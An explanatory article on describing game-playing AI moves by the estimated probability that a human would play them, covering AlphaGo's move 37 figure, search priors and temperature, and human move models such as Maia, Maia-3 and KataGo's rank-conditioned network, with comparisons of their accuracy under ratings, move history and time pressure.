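# Explaining an AI system's moves by how likely a human would be to make them

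## What does it mean to explain a machine's move by how likely a human is to play it?

A human-likelihood explanation describes a machine's choice by estimating how often people would make the same one. Its standard form is "a human would have played this with probability p". The best-known example is from the board game Go. After DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, Google wrote that AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game "had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human".

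Explaining a machine's move by how likely a human is to play it requires a model of people as well as a machine that plays. The playing machine looks for strong moves, whether or not a human would find them. The model of people estimates which moves players make, including their mistakes. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, built such a model for chess and described this as changing the question from "What move should be played?" to "What move will a human play?"

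### Positions, policies and human move models

Chess and Go are two-player games in which players take turns and both see the whole board. In chess, each side moves its pieces and tries to trap the enemy king. In Go, the players place black or white stones and try to capture the opponent's stones or surround empty space (Hassabis, 2016, *AlphaGo*). The discussion below requires no other rules. A *position*, s, is the state of the game, including whose turn it is. A *legal action*, a, is a move that the rules allow in that position. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) reports an average of about 35 legal moves in chess and about 250 in Go.

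A *policy* is a rule that gives each available action a probability in a given position, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The word is neutral about whose behaviour the probabilities concern. A *human move model* is a model that researchers have trained on human decisions, or built to match them, and its policy estimates what people do. The *human-likelihood figure* is the probability that this policy gives to the machine's move:

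p_H(a|s) = the estimated probability that a human in position s would choose action a,

where a is the action the machine chose. The subscript H stands for "human". Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, uses nearly the same notation, with P_H for a policy that imitates people and V_E for the value that an engine (a program that plays or analyses the game) puts on a position.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's model, Maia, shows how to obtain such a policy. It uses the neural network design of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Maia was instead trained on games between people on the website Lichess, and its policy learned to predict the next human move rather than the best move. Maia had nine versions, each trained on 12 million games from one band of ratings (a player's rating rises with wins and falls with losses). A later version,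 Maia-2, covers all levels in a single network. According to *Playing Dumb* (2026), Maia-2 takes in the position and both players' rating categories, and its objective is to match human play at that level, mistakes included. If most players of some strength fall into a trap, a good human move model gives the losing move a high probability.

Such a network outputs a raw score for each move. To turn the scores into probabilities, the program discards the illegal moves, raises the constant e to the power of each remaining score, and divides each result by the sum of the results. With three legal moves and scores of 3.87, 0 and 0, the probabilities are 96%, 2% and 2%.

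Researchers usually grade these models by *move-matching accuracy*, the share of positions in which the model's top move is the one the human played. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which reaches 57.1% on a set of 884,049 positions from fast online games. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) reports a model that also receives information about time and scores 1.34 percentage points higher than Maia-3 on another test set. Even the best published models therefore miss the human move in roughly two positions out of five. Some misses are unavoidable because different people play different moves in the same position, and a single guess cannot match them all. But this measure tests only the top guess, while the human-likelihood figure for an odd move comes from the low-probability end of the model's distribution.

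Very small probabilities are easier to compare on a logarithmic scale. The *surprisal* of a move is −log2 p_H(a|s), measured in bits. A move that everybody plays has a surprisal of 0, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. A move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a surprisal of about 13.3 bits, which makes it slightly rarer than thirteen heads in a row from a fair coin. Carlson's training procedure minimises the average surprisal of moves that people played, though it may use a different logarithm base, which would change the values by a constant factor.

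Surprisal also depends on how many options there are. A player choosing at random among 250 Go moves would produce about 8 bits every time, and among 35 chess moves about 5.1 bits, though none of these moves would really be a surprise. *Satisficing Mentalizing* (2019), a study of programs that predict what others will do, tries both the plain logarithm and a second measure, log(1 + P_max − P(a)), where P_max is the probability of the most likely action. The second measure is zero for the most likely action, however small its probability, and grows with the gap between P_max and P(a). Here, "surprisal" means the plain logarithm.

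### Evaluation and tree search

An *evaluation* is the machine's estimate of how good a position or a move is. The chess engine Stockfish gives it in centipawns, or hundredths of the value of a pawn. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero instead estimates the expected result, on a scale from −1 for a loss, through 0 for a draw, to +1 for a win. Analysts often convert such scores into a chance of winning. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg did this for Stockfish with a table of how often the players in their data had won from positions with a given score. An evaluation converted this way also draws on human games, but it uses their results rather than which moves people prefer.

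Evaluating only the current position is usually too crude a way to choose a move. Strong programs therefore add *tree search*, in which they follow possible moves, the replies to those moves, and so on, building a branching tree of future positions. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) compares this to how many players look ahead in their heads. No program can build the whole tree. *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games* (2025) cites about 10^120 possible games of chess, so a program builds part of the tree and evaluates the positions where it stops.

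AlphaZero's method, Monte Carlo tree search, runs many simulated lines of play from the current position. Carlson gives the rule by which a search of this kind picks the next move to follow. It takes the move with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(total visits to s) / (1 + N(s,a)).

Here Q is the move's average evaluation so far, N is the number of earlier visits to it, and c is a constant. P is the *search prior*, the probability a policy gives the move before the search begins. Suppose c is 1, the position has had 100 visits, and a move has a prior of 0.15. The second term adds 1.5 to the move's total if the search has never tried it, but only 0.15 if nine of the 100 visits went to it. The search therefore examines a move with a high prior early and often, but the results count for more as visits accumulate. When the search ends, AlphaZero plays either the most visited move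 or one drawn at random with probability proportional to its visits.

Maia predicts moves directly from its network, without search. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that this improved accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. Searching ahead makes a program stronger but can make its moves less like those of ordinary players.

### One position, three moves

In this invented example, a machine has analysed a position with three legal moves and played move B. A separate human move model gives the probability that a human would play each move. The machine's own evaluations give its chance of winning after each move.

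| Move | Human probability | Surprisal | Machine's evaluation | Machine's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 0.06 bits | 52% | no |
| B | 2% | 5.6 bits | 56% | yes |
| C | 2% | 5.6 bits | 9% | no |

The human-likelihood figure for B is 2%. People play C just as rarely, yet B is the best move on the board and C all but loses the game. A listener who knew only the 2% could not tell which of the two the machine had played. A and B are only four points apart in evaluation, but a human is 48 times as likely to play A. The human probabilities must add up to 100% because a player makes only one move. The evaluations can add up to 117%, as they do here, because each is a separate estimate of how the game will go after a different move.

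The last column also gives separate information, because a machine doesn't always play the move it rates highest. A machine that picks its move at random in proportion to visits could have played A from the same analysis, and the human-likelihood figure would then have been 96%. Switching to a human move model for much stronger players might raise the probability of B to 30% without changing the machine's evaluation or choice.

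### Probabilities that are easy to confuse

A person who hears "2%" may take it for the machine's confidence in its own move, or for its chance of winning. It is neither, and the confusion is understandable because engines produce several numbers between 0 and 1 for every move. Suppose that in the invented position the machine's search prior for B was 15%, and that B then received 81% of the visits. Four different percentages now belong to one move:

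- 2% is the estimated chance that a human would play B.
- 15% is the weight that the machine's own policy gave B before searching.
- 81% is the share of the search that went to B, which is the nearest thing to the machine's confidence in the move.
- 56% is the machine's estimated chance of winning after B.

A machine's confidence in a move differs most clearly from its confidence in winning when the position is lost. It can devote 99% of its search to a single defensive move because every alternative is worse, and still estimate its chance of winning at 10%.

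Software keeps these numbers separate. *New Human-like Play and Analysis*, the release notes for the human move model of the open-source Go engine KataGo, describes that model as an extra one that the user normally loads alongside the usual network. Accordingly, *katago-analysis 0.1.2*, the Docs.rs documentation for a tool that reads KataGo's output, has separate entries for visits, win rate, policy prior and human policy.

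The meaning of a claim about surprise also depends on which numbers support it. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) measures how counter-intuitive a move is partly by the gap between AlphaZero's prior and the move's share of visits after the search, which would be 66 points for B. This gap compares the machine with itself before and after calculation and uses no human data, so a move could have the same gap even if it were the first choice of nearly every club player.

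In some programs, the estimate of how likely a human is to play a move also helps determine the machine's move. Carlson describes Allie, a chess program whose search takes its prior from a policy trained on human games. The policy's probabilities still estimate what people would play, but they also influence which moves Allie examines and therefore which one it chooses.

### Four questions about a move

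Somebody puzzled by move B may want to know whether the move is unusual, whether it is good, what made the machine choose it, or how the machine works inside. In conversation, "why did it do that?" can mean any of these.

The human-likelihood figure directly measures only how unusual a move is for the people the human move model represents. This can help a beginner who finds B baffling and cannot tell whether the trouble lies in the move or in their own lack of experience. A figure of 2% for experienced players is some evidence that they would have been surprised too. The figure cannot replace the evaluation in judging whether B is good, as move C shows.

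To say what made the machine choose B, we need a *causal explanation*, an account of which factors would have changed the choice if they had been different. In the invented position, the evaluation is an obvious candidate, because the machine would probably have played A if the search had found a strong reply to B and lowered its evaluation to 40%. If the human move model merely runs alongside the engine, the machine would still play B without it. In a program like Allie, deleting the human policy would remove the search prior and might well change the move. Whether a probability can explain a choice it had no part in producing depends on one's theory of explanation.

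A *mechanistic explanation* describes the parts and operations inside the machine that produced its choice, which a percentage does not do. Monroe and colleagues trained an auxiliary network to break Maia-3's internal activity into separate features, and many of these corresponded to recognisable chess tactics, such as the fork, in which one piece attacks two others. They could trace a feature's activity to particular squares of the board. Because Maia-3 is a human move model, such findings could help explain the 2% that a model like it gives to move B. But the engine that played B is a different network, and somebody would have to examine it separately.

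## Where did AlphaGo's "one in ten thousand" for move 37 come from?

AlphaGo played move 37 in the second of its five games against Lee Sedol, in Seoul on 10 March 2016, and won that game (Banks, 2016, *Go wins for Google AI program*). *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go* (Snell, 2016) quotes Cade Metz's account of the move in Wired. In that account, AlphaGo abandoned a group of stones in the lower half of the board and placed a black stone in a different area, just beneath a single white one. Metz wrote that the commentators could not begin to judge whether the move was any good.

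Move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone, usually to press it towards the edge. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reprints part of a 2020 interview with David Silver, the first author of DeepMind's main papers on AlphaGo. Silver said that players learn from an early age to make a shoulder hit only on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made this one on the fifth. Some players thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. By 2020, according to Silver, human players regarded the idea as reasonable.

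Snell also quotes Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten five months earlier: "It's not a human move. I've never seen a human play this move." Fan Hui was already explaining the move by how likely a human would be to make it, though without a number. The move also worked. In a ten-year retrospective, Google DeepMind (2026) says the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win about a hundred moves later.

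### How Hassabis and Silver used the number

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave the figure in a post on Google's blog after the match, introducing it with the words "Based on our data". He presented it as a measure of originality. The figure follows a sentence about the "unprecedented, creative" moves that commentators had seen in AlphaGo's play, and later in the post he concludes that AlphaGo can find solutions that people have learned not to play or would not consider.

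Silver used the figure to describe how AlphaGo had worked. Wired reported that he reviewed the program's calculations in the control room after the game, and that the probability of a human playing move 37 was one in ten thousand. In that account, AlphaGo estimates from its training on human games how likely a person is to make each move, and uses these estimates to guide its search. The search then rated move 37 highly, although the estimates had nearly ruled it out.

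Other versions of the claim differ in small ways that matter for tracing it. Google Arts & Culture has a quotation that attributes the figure to "AlphaGo's calculations", which suggests that the program produced it during the game. Hassabis had written of "our data", which could also mean a later comparison with a collection of human games. DeepMind, Hassabis's company, repeats the number on its AlphaGo page as the chance of the move "being used", without the words "by a human".

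Hassabis gave the same figure for Lee's move 78 in game 4, played on 13 March, which led to Lee's only win of the match. London Review of Books (2016) reports that the move soon became known as the Touch of God. According to the post on Google's blog, it had "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played". A low probability of being played by a human therefore did not distinguish AlphaGo's most famous move from Lee's. The figure was probably rounded, since two moves from different games are unlikely to have had exactly the same probability.

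### The network that predicts human moves

The number most likely came from AlphaGo's policy network. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) described the network's design in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, published six weeks before the match. They used 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on the KGS Go Server, where people play Go online. The players were ranked from 6 to 9 dan (dan are the grades of advanced players, and a higher number means a stronger player). The researchers kept the first million positions for testing and trained the network on the other 28.4 million, using all eight rotations and reflections of each position.

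The network takes in a position as 48 grids of 19 × 19 numbers, which record where the stones are and a few facts about them, such as how many empty points adjoin each group. It gives back a probability for every legal move. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the network's internal weights in the direction that raises

log p(a|s),

where a is the move that the human played in position s. This procedure maximises the likelihood of the human moves, which is the same as minimising their average surprisal. Because of the logarithm, small probabilities count too: when a human has played a move, raising its probability from 0.01% to 0.02% improves the score as much as raising it from 25% to 50%.

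Nobody counted how often people had played move 37. A Go position 36 moves into a game has almost certainly never occurred before, and 160,000 games could not contain ten thousand examples of it. The network has to generalise from positions that are similar in some respects, but its estimate can still be informative. With 36 stones on the board, about 325 points were empty, so a player choosing among them at random would pick any given one about 0.3% of the time. One in 10,000 is about 30 times lower. If a network produced that number, it had learned something that counted against the move, and had not merely failed to recognise it.

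On the test positions, the network's top move matched the human's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier program from another group. A large version of the network achieved this score by averaging its answers over all eight orientations of the board. The averaging took 55 milliseconds per position, which left less time for search. When Silver and colleagues put this more accurate network into AlphaGo, the program won only 5% of its games against the version with the standard network. Against Fan Hui, they used a smaller network that processed each position in one randomly chosen orientation and had an accuracy of 55.4%. This network could give the same rare move different probabilities depending on the orientation.

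AlphaGo also contained a stronger policy network, which the researchers made by copying the human-trained network and having the copy play against earlier versions of itself. Without any search, the stronger network won more than 80% of its games against the original. Yet AlphaGo as a whole played better when its search took its prior from the human-trained network. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people choose among a varied range of promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on the single best one. A search needs a range of candidates to compare. AlphaGo therefore computed human move probabilities because they improved its search.

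### How the search can choose a move with a tiny prior

In January 2016, Hassabis described AlphaGo's search as much more human-like than earlier methods because it examined thousands of times fewer positions than the chess computer Deep Blue. The policy network makes this possible by directing the search towards plausible moves.

1. *Selection.* Starting from the current position, the program follows the move with the highest total of its average evaluation Q and the bonus c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + N), where P is the search prior and N counts the move's own visits. It then does the same in the next position, until it reaches the edge of the tree it has built so far. Against Fan Hui, c was 5.

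2. *Expansion.* Once a move at the edge has had enough visits (more than 40 in the Fan Hui settings, though the program could adjust this number), the program adds the resulting position to the tree. The policy network supplies a prior for every legal move there.

3. *Evaluation.* A second network, the value network, estimates who will win from the position at the edge. The program also plays the game out to the end at high speed, using a small and much cruder policy that had likewise learned from human games. It gives the two results equal weight.

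4. *Backup.* The program adds the visit to N for each move along the path and updates each Q.

When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. Silver and colleagues chose this rule over picking the move with the highest average evaluation, Q, because a few outliers can distort an average.

An example with invented numbers shows how a move with a prior of 0.0001 can be chosen. Suppose only two moves are legal. People expect move A, which has a prior of 0.9999. Its Q stays at 0.10, which means a 55% chance of winning on the scale from −1 to +1. Move B has a prior of 0.0001. Let c be 5, and let an unvisited move have a Q of 0.

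After 100 visits, all of them to A, the totals are

A: 0.10 + 5 × 0.9999 × 10/101 = 0.595

B: 0 + 5 × 0.0001 × 10/1 = 0.005.

The search keeps choosing A for a long time, but A's bonus shrinks with each visit, while B's grows with the square root of the number of visits so far. After 10,000 visits, A's total is 0.150 and B's is 0.050. After about 58,300, both totals are 0.121, and the search visits B for the first time.

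If the evaluation after B is 0.30, a 65% chance of winning, B's total jumps to 0.36 and the search picks it again. If later visits confirm that value, they all go to B. After about 58,300 more, B has more visits than A, and AlphaGo plays it. By then B's bonus has shrunk to almost nothing, and its higher total comes entirely from Q. If time runs out while A still has more visits but B has the higher Q, AlphaGo extends the search, as Silver and colleagues designed it to do.

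If the first visit to B had returned 0 instead of 0.30, B's total would have been 0.06, and the search would have gone back to A until roughly 198,000 visits had accumulated. The search can still try a move with a low prior, but it takes longer to reach that move the first time and longer to return to it after a poor result.

These delays are tolerable on a fast machine. Silver and colleagues report about 1,000 playouts per second per processor thread on an empty board, and their single-machine version ran 40 threads. At that speed, 58,300 visits would take about a second and a half if nothing else slowed the search.

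The same rule applies to the opponent's replies in the search. If AlphaGo's network gave Lee's move 78 a prior near 1 in 10,000, the search would have been slow to examine that reply when AlphaGo was choosing its earlier moves. Hassabis does not discuss in his post whether this contributed to the defeat.

### The temperature setting

Silver and colleagues adjust the policy network's probabilities with a *softmax temperature*, β, before the search uses them. β controls how strongly the conversion of raw scores into probabilities favours the top moves, but it does not change the ranking of the moves. Against Fan Hui, β was 0.67.

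The effect on a rare move is large, and its direction depends on what β means. In the paper, β is an exponent on the network's probability. Taken literally, this flattens the distribution and makes rare moves more likely. For example, 0.0001 to the power 0.67 is about 0.0021. In the more common convention, a program divides the raw scores by the temperature, so a value of 0.67 sharpens the distribution and 0.0001 becomes about 0.000001. Silver and colleagues do not specify which they used. The table shows move B from the invented example under both readings and with no adjustment.

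| Treatment of a raw estimate of 0.01% | Search prior for B | Visits before the first look at B |
|---|---|---|
| β used as an exponent | 0.21% | about 740 |
| No adjustment | 0.01% | about 58,300 |
| β used as a divisor of the raw scores | 0.0001% | about 350 million |

The same network could therefore give the same move a probability of 1 in 10,000, 1 in 480 or 1 in 930,000, depending on where someone reads it. Only the raw probability estimates how likely a human is to play the move, because training fitted the raw probabilities to human moves, while DeepMind chose the temperature to make the program win. If Silver took the number for move 37 from the search in the control room, he may have been looking at the adjusted prior. Neither he nor Hassabis specified which it was.

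### A display of six boards

The 2016 paper contains an early example of human move probabilities beside a machine's own numbers. Silver and colleagues took a position from an informal game against Fan Hui, with AlphaGo to play as Black, and printed it six times:

- the value network's evaluation of the position after each possible move;
- Q for each move, using only the value network;
- Q for each move, using only the fast playouts;
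- the human-trained policy network's probability for each move;
- the percentage of simulations that began with each move;
- the line of play that the search visited most often.

On the boards with numbers, an orange circle marks the highest number and a red circle marks the move AlphaGo played. Readers can check whether the move people were most likely to play was also the one the search examined most or valued most. Fan Hui's reply differed from the one AlphaGo had predicted, but in his commentary after the game he said he preferred the predicted move.

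The board with the human probabilities shows only those above 0.1%. One in 10,000 is 0.01%, so a similar display for move 37 would have left its point empty on that board, while the board for simulations would quite possibly have shown its largest number there. The contrast would have been striking, but the one in 10,000 figure could not have come from such a display, because an empty point could mean one in 2,000 or one in a billion.

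According to the caption, all six boards show how AlphaGo selected its move. For the policy board this is fair in one respect, because the search uses those probabilities, but that doesn't settle whether they were a cause of the final choice.

### What DeepMind has not documented

The program that played Lee was a different version from the one in the 2016 paper. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, later called the two versions AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee, after their opponents. It describes AlphaGo Lee as similar in most respects but "previously unpublished". AlphaGo Lee's policy and value networks were larger, with 256 filters per layer instead of 192, and DeepMind trained them for longer. Its value network learned from fast games that AlphaGo played against itself. The list of differences does not cover whether the policy network's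 training data had also changed.

The policy network used in Seoul may have been trained partly on self-play games. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo*, write that the team produced training data "for the policy and value networks" from self-play games with very short thinking times, such as a quarter of a second per move. They do not name the versions that learned from these games. If the Seoul network was among them, its probabilities would describe a mixture of human and machine play, and "one in ten thousand" would only roughly describe how likely a human was to play move 37. According to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), AlphaGo Lee trained over several months, but it is not known how much of that time went into imitating people and how much into improving the policy afterwards.

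The published temperature may not apply either. Before the match with Lee, Chen and colleagues automatically tuned the program's settings, including the policy network's temperatures. The best values were very different from those the team had found by hand. The tuning aimed only at winning more games, so it did nothing to keep the adjusted prior close to human frequencies.

The number has two plausible sources. The simpler account is that Silver read it from the policy network of the program that had just played. This is probably what happened, and it fits Wired's report and the phrase "AlphaGo's calculations". Alternatively, someone at DeepMind may have later given the position to a network trained only on human games, which would fit "our data" equally well. Deciding between them would require knowing which network produced the figure, what it was trained on, whether the output was raw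 or adjusted, and how many orientations of the board went into it. DeepMind's papers on AlphaGo do not give these details for move 37 or move 78. Even with these details, it would be unclear how far to trust a network's estimate of such a rare event.

### AlphaGo Zero and the loss of the human model

A policy's probabilities estimate how likely a human is to play each move only if the policy learned from human games. AlphaGo Zero, the successor that Silver and colleagues introduced in the later paper, began with random weights and learned entirely by playing against itself. It beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. Like AlphaGo, it has a policy that gives each legal move a probability, and its search uses that policy as a prior in almost the same formula, but its probabilities don't estimate what a human would play.

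The difference lies in the target of the training. In each position of a self-play game, AlphaGo Zero runs a search and converts the visit counts into a set of probabilities, π. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the result of the game, v is the result that the network predicted, and p(a) is the network's probability for move a. The second part is an average surprisal. It is small when the network gives high probabilities to the moves that the search favoured.

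Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on the KGS games. They used the same formula, with less weight on the first part, and set π to 1 for the move the human played and to 0 for all the others. Because this network was trained on human moves, its p estimates what strong amateurs will play, whereas the p trained on the search's preferences estimates what AlphaGo Zero's own search will choose.

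The comparison also showed that predicting human moves and beating human players are different skills. The human-trained network matched 60.4% of the moves in the KGS test set and predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did. But AlphaGo Zero, which was self-taught, overtook the human-trained player in playing strength within the first 24 hours of training. Silver and colleagues took this as a sign that AlphaGo Zero might be learning a strategy "qualitatively different to human play".

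If AlphaGo Zero's policy gave a move a probability of 1 in 10,000, it would mean that its search had seldom favoured such moves in training, but people might still play the move often. AlphaGo's search already used a model of human play, so a figure like the one for move 37 was available as a by-product. To get a comparable figure for AlphaGo Zero, someone would have to train a separate model of human moves and run it on the same position.

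## Which human, in which situation, does the probability describe?

For engines that learned without human games, such as AlphaGo Zero or Leela Chess Zero (an open-source chess program based on AlphaZero's design), the probability that a human would make a move has to come from a separate model of human play. That model's training games and settings determine its *reference class*, the people and circumstances that the probability describes. "A human in the same position" doesn't specify the reference class, because a beginner with five seconds left and a professional with an hour left can face the same board.

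A fuller notation for the figure is p_H(a|s, c), where c stands for the circumstances. These may include the player's rating, the opponent's rating, the earlier moves, the time left and the year. If a model does not take in one of these, its training blends the groups together:

p_H(a|s) = Σ p(c|s) · p_H(a|s, c).

The sum runs over the groups, and p(c|s) is each group's share of the players who reach positions like s in the training games. A model that ignores ratings will therefore give a different probability if its developers add more games by experts, even though no player plays differently.

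### One Go position at three ranks

KataGo's human move model lets the user choose which group of players the probability describes. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, the project released the model in July 2024 after training it on many games by players of all ranks and from different periods. Its rank settings run from 20 kyu, which is close to a beginner, to 9 dan. Kyu grades are below dan grades and count down as players improve.

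In its release notes, KataGo gives the network's predictions for one position with Black to move:

| Rank setting | Most likely move | KataGo's comment on it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 kyu | J17 | simply follows White, attaching a stone to White's |
| 1 dan | H17 or H16 | shows an awareness of good local shape |
| 9 dan | G14 | strikes a specific weak point, and is one of the best moves |

These predictions come from a partly trained version of the network, and the notes list the moves but not their probabilities. Suppose the probabilities for G14 were 0.1% at 20 kyu, 8% at 1 dan and 35% at 9 dan. The surprisal of an engine's choice of G14 would then be 10 bits at 20 kyu, 3.6 bits at 1 dan and 1.5 bits at 9 dan. A network that did not take rank as an input would give a single blended probability that was wrong for all three groups. It would be 14.4% if the groups were equally common in such positions,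 and 5.4% if half the players were 20 kyu, 45% were 1 dan and 5% were 9 dan.

Setting a rank only partly solves the problem, because the network predicts moves without searching. According to KataGo's notes, its predictions are like a top player's "first instinct with no reading", where reading means working out the moves ahead, and they will be less accurate for high dan players, who can read sharply. The 9 dan figure is therefore probably too low for a move that strong players find only by calculation, and a strong engine's surprising moves may often be of this kind.

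Hsueh and Ikeda tested the same network in *Is KataGo HumanSL All You Need for Imitating Human Players' Moves*. It became more human-like when they adjusted its probabilities for each move's distance from the previous one, so the original probabilities had not fully captured how that distance affects people's choices. They also found that a compromise between always playing the most probable move and drawing moves at random from the probabilities produced the desired playing strength better than either method alone.

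### Ratings in chess

Before Maia, developers usually made a chess program play at a human level by weakening a strong engine, most often by limiting how far ahead it could search. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested whether weakened engines choose the moves that weaker people choose. They limited Stockfish to 15 different search depths and found that it matched between 33% and 41% of human moves. All the versions they plotted predicted strong players better than weak ones. At depth 15, Stockfish was 5 percentage points better at matching players rated 1900 than players rated 1100. The strongest versions also best predicted the moves of players at almost every level, including players they would have beaten easily.

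The researchers then tried eight versions of Leela from different stages of its training. The best matched 46% of human moves. One mid-strength version matched 40% whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. An engine can therefore lose about as often as a weak player while making quite different mistakes, so the moves it chooses are poor evidence of what that player would do.

Each of the nine Maia models was trained on players at a particular rating level. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested them on nine sets of about 500,000 positions, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900. Each model predicted moves most accurately for players close to its own training band, often one band higher. The 1100 model's accuracy peaked at 50.8% on players in the 1200 band, and the 1900 model's peaked at 52.9% on players in its own band. The 1900 model's accuracy fell to 46% on players in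 the 1100 band. The top predictions of the 1100 and 1900 models agreed in 65% of positions, so switching between them changed the predicted move about a third of the time.

Because the nine networks were trained separately, a difference between their probabilities for 1400 and 1500 may reflect a real difference between the players, or only chance differences between two training runs. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) calls the original models "volatile" across levels. The probability of the correct move rose steadily with rating in about 1% of positions with the original Maia models and 27% with Maia-2, which uses one network for all levels. Maia-2's design encourages this steady rise but does not enforce it, because real players may not improve steadily in every position.

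Maia-2 has 11 rating categories and learns a list of numbers to represent each one. The lists for the player and the opponent influence which features of the position the network weights. Tang and colleagues could therefore hold a position fixed and change only the ratings. Changing the player's rating altered the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, and changing the opponent's rating did so in up to 6%. The original Maia had learned only from games between players in the same rating band, so it could not separate the effects of the two ratings.

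Maia-3 treats ratings as a continuous scale. Monroe and colleagues followed the design of Allie, the chess program whose search uses a human-trained policy. For a rating k, the network mixes two learned lists of numbers:

e(k) = γ · e_weak + (1 − γ) · e_strong, with γ = (5000 − k)/5000.

A rating of 1500 gives a mixture of 70% weak and 30% strong. The user can also enter 4000. The network would still return probabilities, but they would not describe any existing group of players, because the strongest people are rated around 3000.

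Monroe and colleagues compared the models on the test set that Allie's developers had compiled from blitz games, in which each player usually has between three and eight minutes for the whole game:

| Model | Move-matching accuracy | Takes in earlier moves or positions | Uses search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-3 | 57.1% | yes | no |
| Allie with search | 55.9% | yes | yes |
| Allie without search | 55.7% | yes | no |
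| Maia-2 | 52.0% | no | no |

Search slightly improved Allie's accuracy, whereas it had reduced the original Maia's. So whether search makes predictions less human depends on how a program uses it. The gap of about five points between Maia-2 and Maia-3 reflects the test conditions as well as better design. Maia-2 learned from rapid games but was tested on blitz games, which are shorter. Tang and colleagues measured Maia-2's accuracy at 53.25% on a test set they chose themselves.

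All these ratings are from Lichess. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg collected their data, the average rating there was 1525, about 10% of players were above 2000, and each player had separate ratings for different speeds of game. A rating of 1500 on another website or in tournament play may indicate a different level of skill. The original Maia models stop at the 1900 band, and Maia-2 puts everyone above 2000 into one category. That category includes good club players as well as grandmasters, so a probability from it would be weak evidence that a grandmaster would almost never play a move.

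### The moves that led to the position

In chess, an ideal player can choose the best move from the board alone, apart from a few facts such as whether a player may still castle (a special move of king and rook) and whether the position has occurred before. Tang and colleagues relied on this when they left earlier positions out of Maia-2. They accepted that history could influence people but described its effects as "anecdotally small".

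An earlier result and several later ones make that assumption doubtful. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg gave the original Maia the previous 12 half-moves (a half-move is one move by one player) and gained about 3 percentage points in accuracy. Monroe and colleagues list the original Maia as having no history, which conflicts with this description. Giving their own model the seven previous positions raised its accuracy substantially, but extending the record to 31 positions gave no significant further gain.

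Tarun Kumar S (2026), in *Otter*, reports a larger effect. Otter is a fairly small network that learned from 117 million rapid games played on Lichess in 2024. One part of it processes the board, and another processes the last 20 half-moves. The network then combines the two, so that each square on the board can draw on particular earlier moves. The test set contained 1.1 million positions from February 2025, divided equally among 11 rating groups:

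| Version of Otter | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|
| Board and ratings only | 47.61% |
| With the last 20 half-moves | 52.85% |
| With the last 20 half-moves and the clock | 55.23% |

Most of the useful history is recent. When Tarun Kumar S gave the full model only the last five half-moves, its accuracy was still 54.03%. History also helped early in the game. In the first ten half-moves, the full model was 12.63 percentage points more accurate than the version with only the board and ratings, possibly because a few moves are enough to show which opening a player prefers.

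Otter's results are weaker evidence that its design beats Maia-2's. Tarun Kumar S compares Otter's 55.23% with the 53.25% that Tang and colleagues published for Maia-2, but the two numbers come from different test sets. Otter's board-only version also scored 5.64 points below Maia-2, which also takes only the board and ratings as input. Some of the gain from adding move history may therefore have made up for a weak board network, since the last few moves also help show which pieces are under attack.

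If history improves predictions, a human-likelihood figure can mean two different things. A model without history estimates what people do in this position however they reached it, while a model with history estimates what they do after this particular sequence of moves. When a machine is playing, that sequence includes the machine's own moves. AlphaGo had played 18 of the 36 moves before move 37, so a model given the whole game would estimate what a person would do after making those 18 moves. If some of those moves were unusual, few people in the training data would have played similarly.

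For Go, the user can choose whether the probability takes earlier moves into account. KataGo's documentation describes a setting that makes the engine ignore them. It also tells users not to invent a move order for a position with no recorded history, since the network may use the order in its predictions.

### Running out of time

The original Maia's training and test data left out the fastest games and any move made with less than 30 seconds left on the player's clock. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg wanted to avoid situations in which people move at random, and thought players in very fast games often care more about the clock than about good moves. Monroe and colleagues trained Maia-3 only on blitz games and removed all positions after a player first fell below 30 seconds. This filtering made the data cleaner but also narrowed the reference class to people who still had time to think.

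*Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* restored the positions played under time pressure. Its model uses the same design as Maia-3 and adds four inputs: the time allowed at the start of the game, each player's remaining time (two inputs), and how quickly the players made the last eight half-moves. To isolate the effect of time, the researchers trained a second model of the same size for the same number of steps with the time inputs set to zero. They tested both models on about 1.49 million positions from May 2026, including some from very fast games.

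| Measure | Model without the clock | Model with the clock | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all positions | 55.46% | 56.19% | |
| Accuracy, over 50% of starting time left | 54.18% | 54.76% | |
| Accuracy, under 5% of starting time left | 56.61% | 59.05% | |
| Blunder rate, under 5% of starting time left | 9.5% | 11.4% | 11.6% |

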